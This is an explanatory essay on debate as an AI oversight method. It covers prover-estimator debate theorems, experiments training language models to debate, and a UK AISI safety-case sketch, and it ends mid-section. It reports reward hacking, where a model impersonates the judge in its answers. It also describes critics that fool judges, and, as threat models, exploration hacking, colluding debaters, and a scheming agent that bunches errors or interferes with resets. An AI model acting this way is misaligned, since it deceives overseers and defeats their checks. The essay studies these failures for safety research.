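The honest debater can win with little computation only if the whole argument is short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant sacrifice. For example, an AI that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works and have an answer ready for any plausible objection. The paper's protocol avoids this requirement by having one debater assign probabilities to the other's claims.

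A model may also produce right answers that it can't justify at a reasonable length. It might identify a right answer from patterns in its training data, while an argument that a person could check would be as long as the data itself. Barnes and Christiano noticed the same problem in human experts, who are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

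The proof also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements and that those judgements are right, apart from random variation. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a dishonest debater can exploit that error. When a question calls for a plan or a proof, Alice has to come up with one, and the guarantee covers only the work that remains after she has it.

### What each version establishes

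The two versions differ most in whether a fast method exists for playing the honest strategy.

| Claim about the honest winning strategy | Original debate | Doubly-efficient debate |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Yes, for every problem in PSPACE | Yes, if a program that people can check step by step answers the question |
| A method finds it | Yes, backward induction | Yes, running the program |
| A fast method finds it | None known in general | Yes, if the program is fast and Alice has any plan or proof it needs |
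| People could recognise it | Not in general | Yes, as written instructions, but not inside a trained network |
| Training arrives at it | Not proved | Not proved |

In both versions, the judge can see who won a particular debate, but as in Hex, a win does not prove that the winner's strategy beats every opponent.

Doubly-efficient debate makes training more likely to work, because a debater with limited computing power can earn a higher average reward by defending the right answer. But training may still fail to settle on the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both AIs learn to be honest and then, with no lies to refute, forget how to refute them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

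## Prover-estimator debate: an honest overseer built from the system it checks

Doubly-efficient debate rules out lies that nobody can locate, but it requires Alice to write out her whole argument. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, drops that requirement. The two AIs follow a single branch of the argument, as in the original debate game. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one.

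*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't point to one, and the author may not be able to either. The reviewer can still give an honest and useful answer by reporting a low probability that the code works.

### The protocol

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They debate a yes-or-no question as follows:

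1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. These imply a new probability for the claim itself. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
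4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 start again with that.
5. After d rounds of splitting, Alice says in which direction Bob's last probability is wrong, and the judge checks that one claim directly. She gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last step, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice cannot tailor it to what Bob has said.

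The stakes rise each round by a factor ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive a claim is to mistakes about its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are all within some small amount ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the claim is within ρ × ε of the truth.

Suppose Alice says that a drug works, and everyone agrees that it does if at least two of three studies are sound. All three are sound. If Bob gives each study at most a 10% chance of being unsound, he expects at most 0.3 unsound studies, so the chance that two or more are unsound is at most 15%, and the argument is 1.5-stable. If the conclusion needed all three studies to be sound, the chance that it fails could be as high as 30%, and the argument would only be 3-stable.

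The table shows what an honest Alice earns on average in a debate with one round of splitting and ρ = 1.5. Bob treats the studies as independent.

| Bob's probability for the drug | Bob's probability for each study | Starting reward | Splitting round | Judge's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

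Bob does best by telling the truth from the start. In the second row, he keeps understating the evidence until the judge looks at a study and finds it sound. In the third row, he becomes nearly truthful about the studies, but they imply a 99% probability that the drug works, which contradicts his earlier 30%.

### What an honest prover can secure

The first half of the main theorem, called completeness, covers the case where Alice tells the truth. If she can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way of splitting the question, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.

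To see where this number comes from, count the rounds down from d to 0, with the judge's round as round 0. Let e_k be the size of Bob's error about the claim under discussion in round k. Alice always names the right direction and picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. By stability, Bob's new probabilities put him within ρ × e_(k−1) of the truth about the current claim. Alice therefore gains at least

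(e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

When we add up the rounds, each error cancels with the same error in the next round, and the judge's round cancels the last error. This leaves e_d/ρ^d, where e_d is Bob's error about the original question. The starting reward adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1). Since ρ is at least 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever e_d is.

### What a dishonest prover can gain

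The other half of the theorem, called soundness, limits what Alice can earn by answering wrongly. For every prover and every margin η (eta) above zero, there is an estimator that holds her average reward to at most

a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. The size of this estimator is O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits. Each step of its computation may include running the prover, and the O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Soundness doesn't require stability, so Alice cannot escape the limit by arguing in a convoluted way.

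A small version of the factoring lie shows why. Alice says a composite number is prime and supports this with ten claims, each that a different interval contains no factor. One claim is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the number is composite, so he gives her answer a probability of 0 and she gets no starting reward. He then gives each claim a 90% probability and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with his first one, so Alice gains nothing in that round either.

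She now picks an interval. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her expected gain is zero. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses swap and her expected gain is still zero. She could profit only by knowing where the factor is. Bob no longer needs to know this, and he knows no more about it than she does.

If η is a tenth of the honest reward, an Alice who is right about a fraction a of the questions can earn at most (a + 0.1) times what an honest Alice can secure. So if the estimator always responds as well as it can, an Alice who is right less than 90% of the time would earn more by becoming honest.

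One honest strategy for Alice, the prover, works against every estimator, but Bob, the estimator, may need a different strategy for each one Alice could use. The result is therefore about a Stackelberg game, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it.

### What "comparable effort" can mean

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's computational effort as comparable to the prover's. In complexity theory, this can allow a very large multiple. Take ρ = 4, three rounds of splitting and three subclaims each time. An honest Alice can secure 1/4⁴ = 1/256. If η is a tenth of that, or 1/2,560, the formula gives

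3 × 2⁹ × 3² × 2,560² × n ≈ 9 × 10^10 × n.

For a 1,000-bit question, about the length of one sentence, Bob may have to run Alice about 90 trillion times. At one second per run, a million copies of Alice working in parallel would need nearly three years. That is for an argument with only 27 final claims, few enough for the judge to read them all.

The value ρ = 4 is also larger than necessary. Three subclaims that are each off by at most ε can shift the main claim by at most 3ε, so every argument that splits three ways is 3-stable. The table compares values of ρ, with three subclaims per split and η set to a tenth of the honest reward.

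| Final claims | ρ | Honest reward is at least | Size of the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.5 | 1/5 | 3.5 × 10^7 × n |
| 27 | 3 | 1/81 | 9.1 × 10^9 × n |
| 27 | 4 | 1/256 | 9.1 × 10^10 × n |
| 1.6 million | 1.5 | 1/292 | 2.2 × 10^12 × n |
| 1.6 million | 3 | 1/4.8 million | 5.9 × 10^20 × n |

For the longer argument, a trainer might notice the reward if stability holds, but otherwise the reward would disappear in the noise. Wide splits have another drawback, which is that going from three subclaims to ten raises the factor 2^(3q) from 512 to about a billion, because Bob may need a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

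These are upper bounds, and a smaller estimator might do as well. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether one of the factors is necessary. "Comparable" still has a definite meaning, because the multiple depends on the length of the question and the shape of the argument. It stays the same even if Alice's subclaims are impossible to solve, whereas in the original debate game Bob might have had to factor RSA-2048.

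### How to build the estimator

The proof builds Bob from Alice by repeated correction. For each set of subclaims:

1. Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false as equally likely.
2. The procedure looks for a test that can tell his probabilities from the truth. A test is a short computation that may run Alice, such as asking her which subclaim she would pick and in which direction she thinks Bob is wrong. It succeeds if its average result on the correct answers differs noticeably from its average result on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.
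3. If a test succeeds, Bob's probabilities move a small step in the direction that reduces the difference. The procedure then adjusts them so that they again add up to one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no test succeeds.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess through a series of small corrections. A general theorem limits the number of corrections needed. The finished Bob consists of the starting guess and the list of corrections, so he is fairly small. His probabilities may still be far from the truth on a particular question, but Alice can no longer exploit the errors.

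In the interval example, the first correction might raise Bob's estimate for each claim from 50% towards 90%, because nine claims in ten are true. If Alice were skilled at recognising intervals without factors, a test could use that skill to expose errors in Bob's estimates, and a later correction would build the same skill into them.

Bob therefore uses Alice's ability against her, as in a strategy-stealing argument. In Nash's proof the stolen strategy doesn't exist, but here Alice is an actual program that Bob can run, and the soundness proof shows how to turn her into an estimator.

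The algorithm "cannot be run", according to the paper's appendix, because step 2 compares Bob's probabilities with the correct answers. Finding those answers would take exponential computing power, and a trainer who already had them would not need a debate. AISI thinks an exponential-time algorithm is probably unavoidable, but nobody has proved it. One goal in the agenda is to find a proof, a counterexample or extra assumptions that would allow a faster method.

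So a method for finding the estimator exists, but it is too slow. Once built, the estimator doesn't need correct answers to run. The theorem shows that prover-estimator debate has a policy that is compact and quick to run but hard to find. Bodwin and Grossman left open whether Hex has such a policy.

A trainer would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough Bob. The theorem makes this more plausible, since it shows that a network of limited size could be good enough, and the judge's verdicts provide some information about the truth. But it doesn't show that training would find such a network, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that their trained agents settled into degenerate strategies. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post whether the existence of small circuits for Bob might be too weak a result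 to matter in practice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a trainer could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked, because the reward falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers. This test is reliable only if training has also made Bob a good estimator, because a dishonest Alice could earn a high reward against a poor one.

Bob also has to be able to use what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Irving thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

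### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them essential. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but he doesn't know which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being correct and the conclusion a 0% chance. His estimates are consistent, and the judge can only catch an error of one percentage point on a single step. In a debate with one round of splitting, Alice earns 0.01, whereas she could have secured 0.25 with a 2-stable argument.

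Bob's estimates would be right if the proof contained one flaw that neither debater could find. He cannot tell such a proof from a sound one, so if he trusted both, Alice could win with flawed proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true answers for this reason. They argue that people should be suspicious anyway of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Researchers who pool the results of drug trials, for instance, often repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them.

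Alice needs only one stable argument for each answer, and training rewards her for finding it, but some true answers may have none that she can find. AISI expects most real problems to contain at least one fragile point, such as deciding what the question means before collecting evidence. The theorems treat these points as known to everyone, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

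The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, which can be very different. Suppose three studies are all sound, and Bob gives each a 95% chance of being sound but says that if one is unsound, they all are. Each overall probability is off by only five points. But if he assumes the first study is unsound, he gives the second a 0% chance of being sound, which is off by 100 points. A condition that covers only small conditional errors doesn't apply to Bob, although his overall estimates look reasonable. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it and joined the paper as co-authors.

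One way to make an argument stable is to replace each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that voting makes the argument stable if there is enough independent evidence. However, evidence that looks independent may share a hidden flaw. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that adding more of such evidence may not make the vote any safer.

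*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a similar requirement in a protocol with only one AI. The AI proves to a weak checker that it has correctly carried out a long computation, including many calls to human judgement. One version works if changing a small fraction of the judgements would not change the result, because the checker can then examine a random sample. If 1% of the judgements are wrong, a sample of 300 will include a wrong one about 95% of the time. But if the result depends on a single wrong judgement among a million, the same sample will almost certainly miss it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation of this kind. The difficulty with fragile arguments is therefore not due only to the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose.

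### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano in 2020, was impressed by the theorem but did not think it should change people's minds much about how serious the problem is. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it promises to avoid obfuscation. In her view, it was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, and the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look just like dishonest ones. She doesn't think the protocol does this for the examples in her original post.

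Irving agreed that the result left the practical question open. He wanted more experiments with human debaters and better collections of test questions, because he thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes asked for well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She argued that an experiment should test whether judges get the right answer very reliably, not only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

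She also thought the stability condition was very strong. As she read the 2025 definition, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which excludes any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected theorem allows ρ to be greater than one, so a proof with three essential steps at each level now qualifies with ρ = 3, though the table above shows how demanding that becomes in a long argument.

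Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. The first is that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare, either because they are hard to construct for most false claims or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thought the latter explanation had easy counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no argument for the translation that a person could follow. The second is a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which part would contain a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians often know this about a proof because they can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right. Such a protocol could accept some long and fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

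Irving stressed that Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims, because stability alone is not enough. One could rewrite almost any problem in an artificial algebraic form that provides plenty of independent evidence, but Alice would have no idea how to answer the new questions.

Another commenter asked what happens if people are biased, for example if they always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Alice could then choose subclaims that make the judge's opinions inconsistent with one another, and Bob would lose whether he disagreed with the judge or contradicted himself. Irving called this a big issue and split the safety question in two. The first question is whether the answer would be safe if people evaluated every branch of the argument in full, allowing for their mistakes. The second is whether training on debates produces the same answer as that full evaluation. The theorem addresses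 only the second question, and a consistent human bias can be enough to make the fully evaluated answer unsafe.

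## Language models trained to debate, and a safety case that relies on them

The theorem on prover-estimator debate shows that a good enough estimator exists, but a developer would have to rely on training to find it. In 2026, several teams trained language models to debate. One team's models learned almost nothing, another team's critic learned to fool the judge, and a team at Google DeepMind got a small but lasting improvement. A safety case that UK AISI sketched in 2025 assumes that training brings both debaters close to the best possible strategies, so an improvement alone would not be enough to support it.

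### Why training can miss an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. At each step, gradient training changes a player's strategy slightly, in the direction that would improve that player's result against the opponent's current strategy. Players stay at an equilibrium if they start there, but may never reach one if they start elsewhere.

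Matching Pennies shows how this can happen. Let x be how strongly Alice leans towards heads and y how strongly Bob does, with negative numbers for tails. To keep the sums simple, x and y have no limits. Alice wants the coins to match, so suppose she gains x × y on average and Bob loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither can gain by leaning either way.

Alice's gain rises with x at the rate y, and Bob's rises with y at the rate −x. If both take steps of size one half at the same time, then

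new x = x + y/2 and new y = y − x/2.

Suppose they start at x = 1 and y = 0. Alice leans towards heads, so Bob starts leaning towards tails. Alice then shifts towards tails to match him, which gives Bob a reason to turn back to heads, and so on. Squaring and adding the two equations gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = 1.25 × (x² + y²),

so they move further from the equilibrium with every step. Smaller steps slow this down but don't stop it.

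*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) analyses games of this kind, in which the payoff is linear in each player's choice. Simultaneous gradient steps diverge, while players who take turns cycle. In an "optimistic" variant, each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which anticipates the opponent's next step. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) notes that this variant reaches the equilibrium in such games. The table gives the distance from the equilibrium in the example.

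| How the players update | Start | After 4 steps | After 8 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 1 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 9.31 |
| In turn | 1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Both at once, optimistic | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Many learning methods guarantee only that the average of the players' strategies over training converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) explains. The latest strategies may not converge, yet developers normally deploy the latest network. To play the average strategy instead, they would have to save a copy of the network at every training step and pick one at random for each answer.

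Neural network training can also stop before it finds the best strategy. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019), each player adjusts the weights of a function whose output is their strategy in a simple game. Training can stop where small changes in the weights no longer change the strategy, even though a different strategy would earn a higher reward. A debater's reward may therefore level off either because the debater has found its best strategy or because training has stopped at such a point.

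### Small models in a prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou were the first to train language models in a prover-estimator debate. Both debaters began as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and each had its own copy of the weights. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. The prover defended one of the answers. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge and checked the final claim.

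Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth round, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Over as many as 100 rounds, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

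According to the abstract, the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. For the prover, the measurements suggest a simpler explanation, which is that it still behaved much as it had at the start. It received at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. So the experiment gives little evidence about what longer training would have produced.

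The experiment also met few of the theorem's conditions. In the theorem, Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on the correct verdict for each subclaim. Their prover did not say whether an estimate was too high or too low, although the protocol's rewards depend on this.

The theorem's guarantee for an honest prover also requires a stable argument and subclaims that she can answer. A prover whose subclaims are off topic meets neither requirement. Guan and Hou tried to account for stability by taking a majority vote over several checks of the final claim. This makes the verdict on that claim more reliable, but the argument built on it can be as unstable as before.

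They updated Bob several times for each update to Alice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues advised, so that Alice would learn against something close to Bob's best response. But Bob never became a good estimator.

Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol. They describe the failures as structural, caused by a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient training rather than by the models' size. But they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely reasons the models learned little. They did not test arguments with hidden flaws.

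### A stronger model and a simpler debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent can prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, a judge model's verdicts provide the reward for training another model. The model in training often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

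A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a competition maths problem, Bob writes a short critique, and a judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. In debate training, the experimenters used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with the same training without Bob, and with training that rewarded Alice directly for matching the answer key.

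Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The comparison pools three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

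The more important difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without an answer key, where a developer could not tell when to stop training.

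The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Even with a limit, Bob used capital letters and insisted that her solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain it. But a word limit may prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

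Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the debaters' performance against each other cycled during training. They matched copies of Alice from different points in training against slightly earlier and later copies of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable and showed no clear cycle.

This still doesn't show that the debaters had reached an equilibrium. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and he learned reasonably well. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Bob's reward in ordinary debates had levelled off early, so he may have had an ability that debate training did not bring out, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent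 to reward it.

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with another 2026 experiment, in which a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated easier maths problems. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the accuracy of the proposed solutions fell between the levels reached by training without a critic and training with an answer key. But the critic learned to make harsh, empty criticisms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results came from a single random seed.

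A proposer can keep improving even as the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average. The training signal disappears only if the critic becomes equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions.

The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which left it room to improve. The Google model still had to learn to solve its problems and to criticise solutions. The critic in the Qwen experiment may therefore have had more to gain from rhetoric than from getting better at finding errors.

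Guan and Hou's models, by contrast, could barely play the game. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a similar limit without any training. Debate helped a weak judge more than hearing from a single AI did, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Debaters may also need a minimum level of ability, because reinforcement learning can't reward good subclaims if the prover almost never produces any.

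Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and selecting the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference. But in preliminary runs at Google, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none.

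This may be because a long training run gives Alice more opportunity to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses than choosing among 10 or 20 solutions does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one.

The debates at Google had no subclaims or probabilities, so the prover-estimator theorem does not apply to them. Neither their success nor Guan and Hou's failure settles whether the theorem is correct. The Google debates do show that training against an opponent can keep a weak judge useful for longer, at least in maths and with a word limit.

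### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI's sketch of one covers an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes repeated debates about whether its claims are true.

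The argument has four main claims, and the table splits the first two into parts. A pair of strategies is a local equilibrium if neither debater can gain by slightly changing its own strategy, and a global equilibrium if neither can gain by any change to its own strategy. ε (epsilon) is the largest share of answers that may be wrong.

| Claim, in order | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1a. Debaters of practical size exist that are close to a global equilibrium | A theorem |
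| 1b. Training has reached a local equilibrium | Observation: rewards have levelled off and the answers look reasonable |
| 1c. This local equilibrium is close to a global one | Training having explored enough |
| 2a. Near any global equilibrium, the system gives nearly the same answers as a full evaluation of every branch of the argument | A theorem |
| 2b. That full evaluation is mostly right, even with small errors in it | Accurate human judgement and stable arguments |
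| 3. The share of wrong answers stays below ε in use | Continued training during use |
| 4. With so few wrong answers, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm | Single errors being tolerable |

The prover-estimator theorem is meant to establish 1a and 2a, but it establishes 1a only relative to Alice's size, and 2a only for stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer. UK AISI had no evidence that the full evaluation would stay mostly right despite small errors, and it expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

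### Whether training has explored enough

UK AISI calls the lack of support for 1c a major gap. The sketch cites a fast method for finding equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but that result is weak evidence about language models. Training might stop at a poor local equilibrium by accident. UK AISI guesses that the greater danger is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy because success would reinforce it. For example, Bob might know an argument that exposes Alice's lies but never use it. Training cannot reward an argument that nobody makes, so both players' rewards would level off and 1b would appear to hold.

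A guarantee against exploration hacking would have to show that the debaters are not giving up a large reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to provide one. UK AISI suggests several lines of research, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward barely fell, that would be some evidence against exploration hacking. Another idea is to take the best of many answers from a trusted model and use its reward to estimate how much the trained model should have been able to find.

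Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that two misaligned debaters could easily cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope to prevent this by starting with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and training them in a way that discourages collusion.

### When single errors are tolerable

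To illustrate claim 4 with numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and it would need ten bad actions to sabotage the research. It then takes one bad action per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a single run is about 1 in 9 million.

A scheming agent might save its errors for one occasion. The average would still be 0.1% if 99 runs contained no bad actions and the hundredth contained 100. The safety case therefore has to limit how far errors can bunch together, as well as their average rate. UK AISI proposes retraining the agent during use and resetting the data centre after each run, but notes that a system might interfere with the reset or coordinate with copies of itself without communicating.

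If one wrong action could do unacceptable harm, claim 4 fails no matter how rare such actions are. Claim 3 fails too, because retraining after the mistake would come too late.

### The argument without the training claim

Without claim 1c, the theorem still shows that good debaters exist, and the developer can still see that rewards have levelled off. A system close to a global equilibrium still gives few wrong answers (claim 2). But there is no longer any reason to think that the trained system is close to one, so we can't use claim 2 to infer how often the trained system is wrong.

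The last two claims are then unsupported. Under Claim 3, the error rate will stay below ε, but we don't know that it was below ε in the first place. Claim 4 depends on a calculation that uses the error rate. If 30% of the agent's actions are bad instead of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 actions contains about 300 bad ones, far more than the ten the agent needs for sabotage. The developer is in the same position as the hospital that knows one of its two doors leads to the ward, but with far more possible policies than the hospital has doors.

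A developer could try to measure the error rate instead of deriving it from an equilibrium. This works for tasks with an answer key. In the Google experiment, however, about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong when debate performed best. A low error rate on such tasks might not carry over to open-ended research, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

UK AISI recommends combining the debate argument with independent evidence, such as tests that give a model opportunities to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. If training had not reached the equilibrium, this evidence could still support a safety case, but it would have to establish the system's safety without relying on the debate theorems.

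## Neural networks that are proved to exist and cannot be computed

A developer may know that a good debater exists but have no way to know whether training will find it. Mathematicians have studied the same problem in the simpler setting of neural networks that label images or reconstruct them from incomplete measurements. For some tasks, a reliable network exists, but every learning method in a broad class would take far too long to find it. For others, no algorithm can produce the network to the required accuracy, however long it runs.

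### Small changes that fool a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Suppose the hospital's robot photographs each door, and a neural network decides whether the door leads to the ward or to the scanner room. The network may be right about almost every ordinary photograph but wrong about one altered too slightly for a person to notice, which researchers call an adversarial example. In a typical case from *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, a network correctly labelled 89.37% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. After a slight change to each image, it got 9.39% right, which is worse than guessing.

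The attack moves every number in the image up or down by the same small amount, choosing the direction that increases the network's error. These changes add up because there are so many. For example, a simple classifier might add or subtract each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and pick a label according to whether the total is above zero. Changing every number by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the total by 30.72. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.55, so a test with random noise would miss the weakness.

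A classifier is robust to changes of size up to ε if, for at least 99% of the inputs in each category, it correctly labels the input and everything within distance ε of it. The same classifier must withstand every change the attacker is allowed to make.

### What universal approximation promises

Universal approximation theorems show that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. In the best-known version, one hidden layer is enough if it can be as wide as necessary and its activation function is not a polynomial.

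A robust network therefore exists whenever the categories are well separated. Suppose every photograph of a ward door is at least a distance D from every photograph of a scanner-room door. For any picture, let w be its distance from the nearest ward photograph and s its distance from the nearest scanner-room photograph. The function w/(w + s) is continuous. It is at most 1/4 for any picture within D/4 of a ward photograph, and at least 3/4 for any picture within D/4 of a scanner-room photograph. A network that stays within 0.2 of this function and separates the categories at 1/2 therefore still classifies every photograph correctly after any change of up to D/4.

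The argument doesn't provide the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To calculate them from this function, we would need every possible photograph of both kinds of door. Even if we knew the function, the obvious method of copying its values at each point on a grid would be infeasible, because a grid with ten values for each of 3,072 numbers has 10^3072 points.

Finding weights can be hard even for a tiny network. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest, which shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output can fit a given list of labelled examples. A fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest suitable network is also hard. But both are worst-case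 results, and training often works well in practice.

### Why robust training might fail

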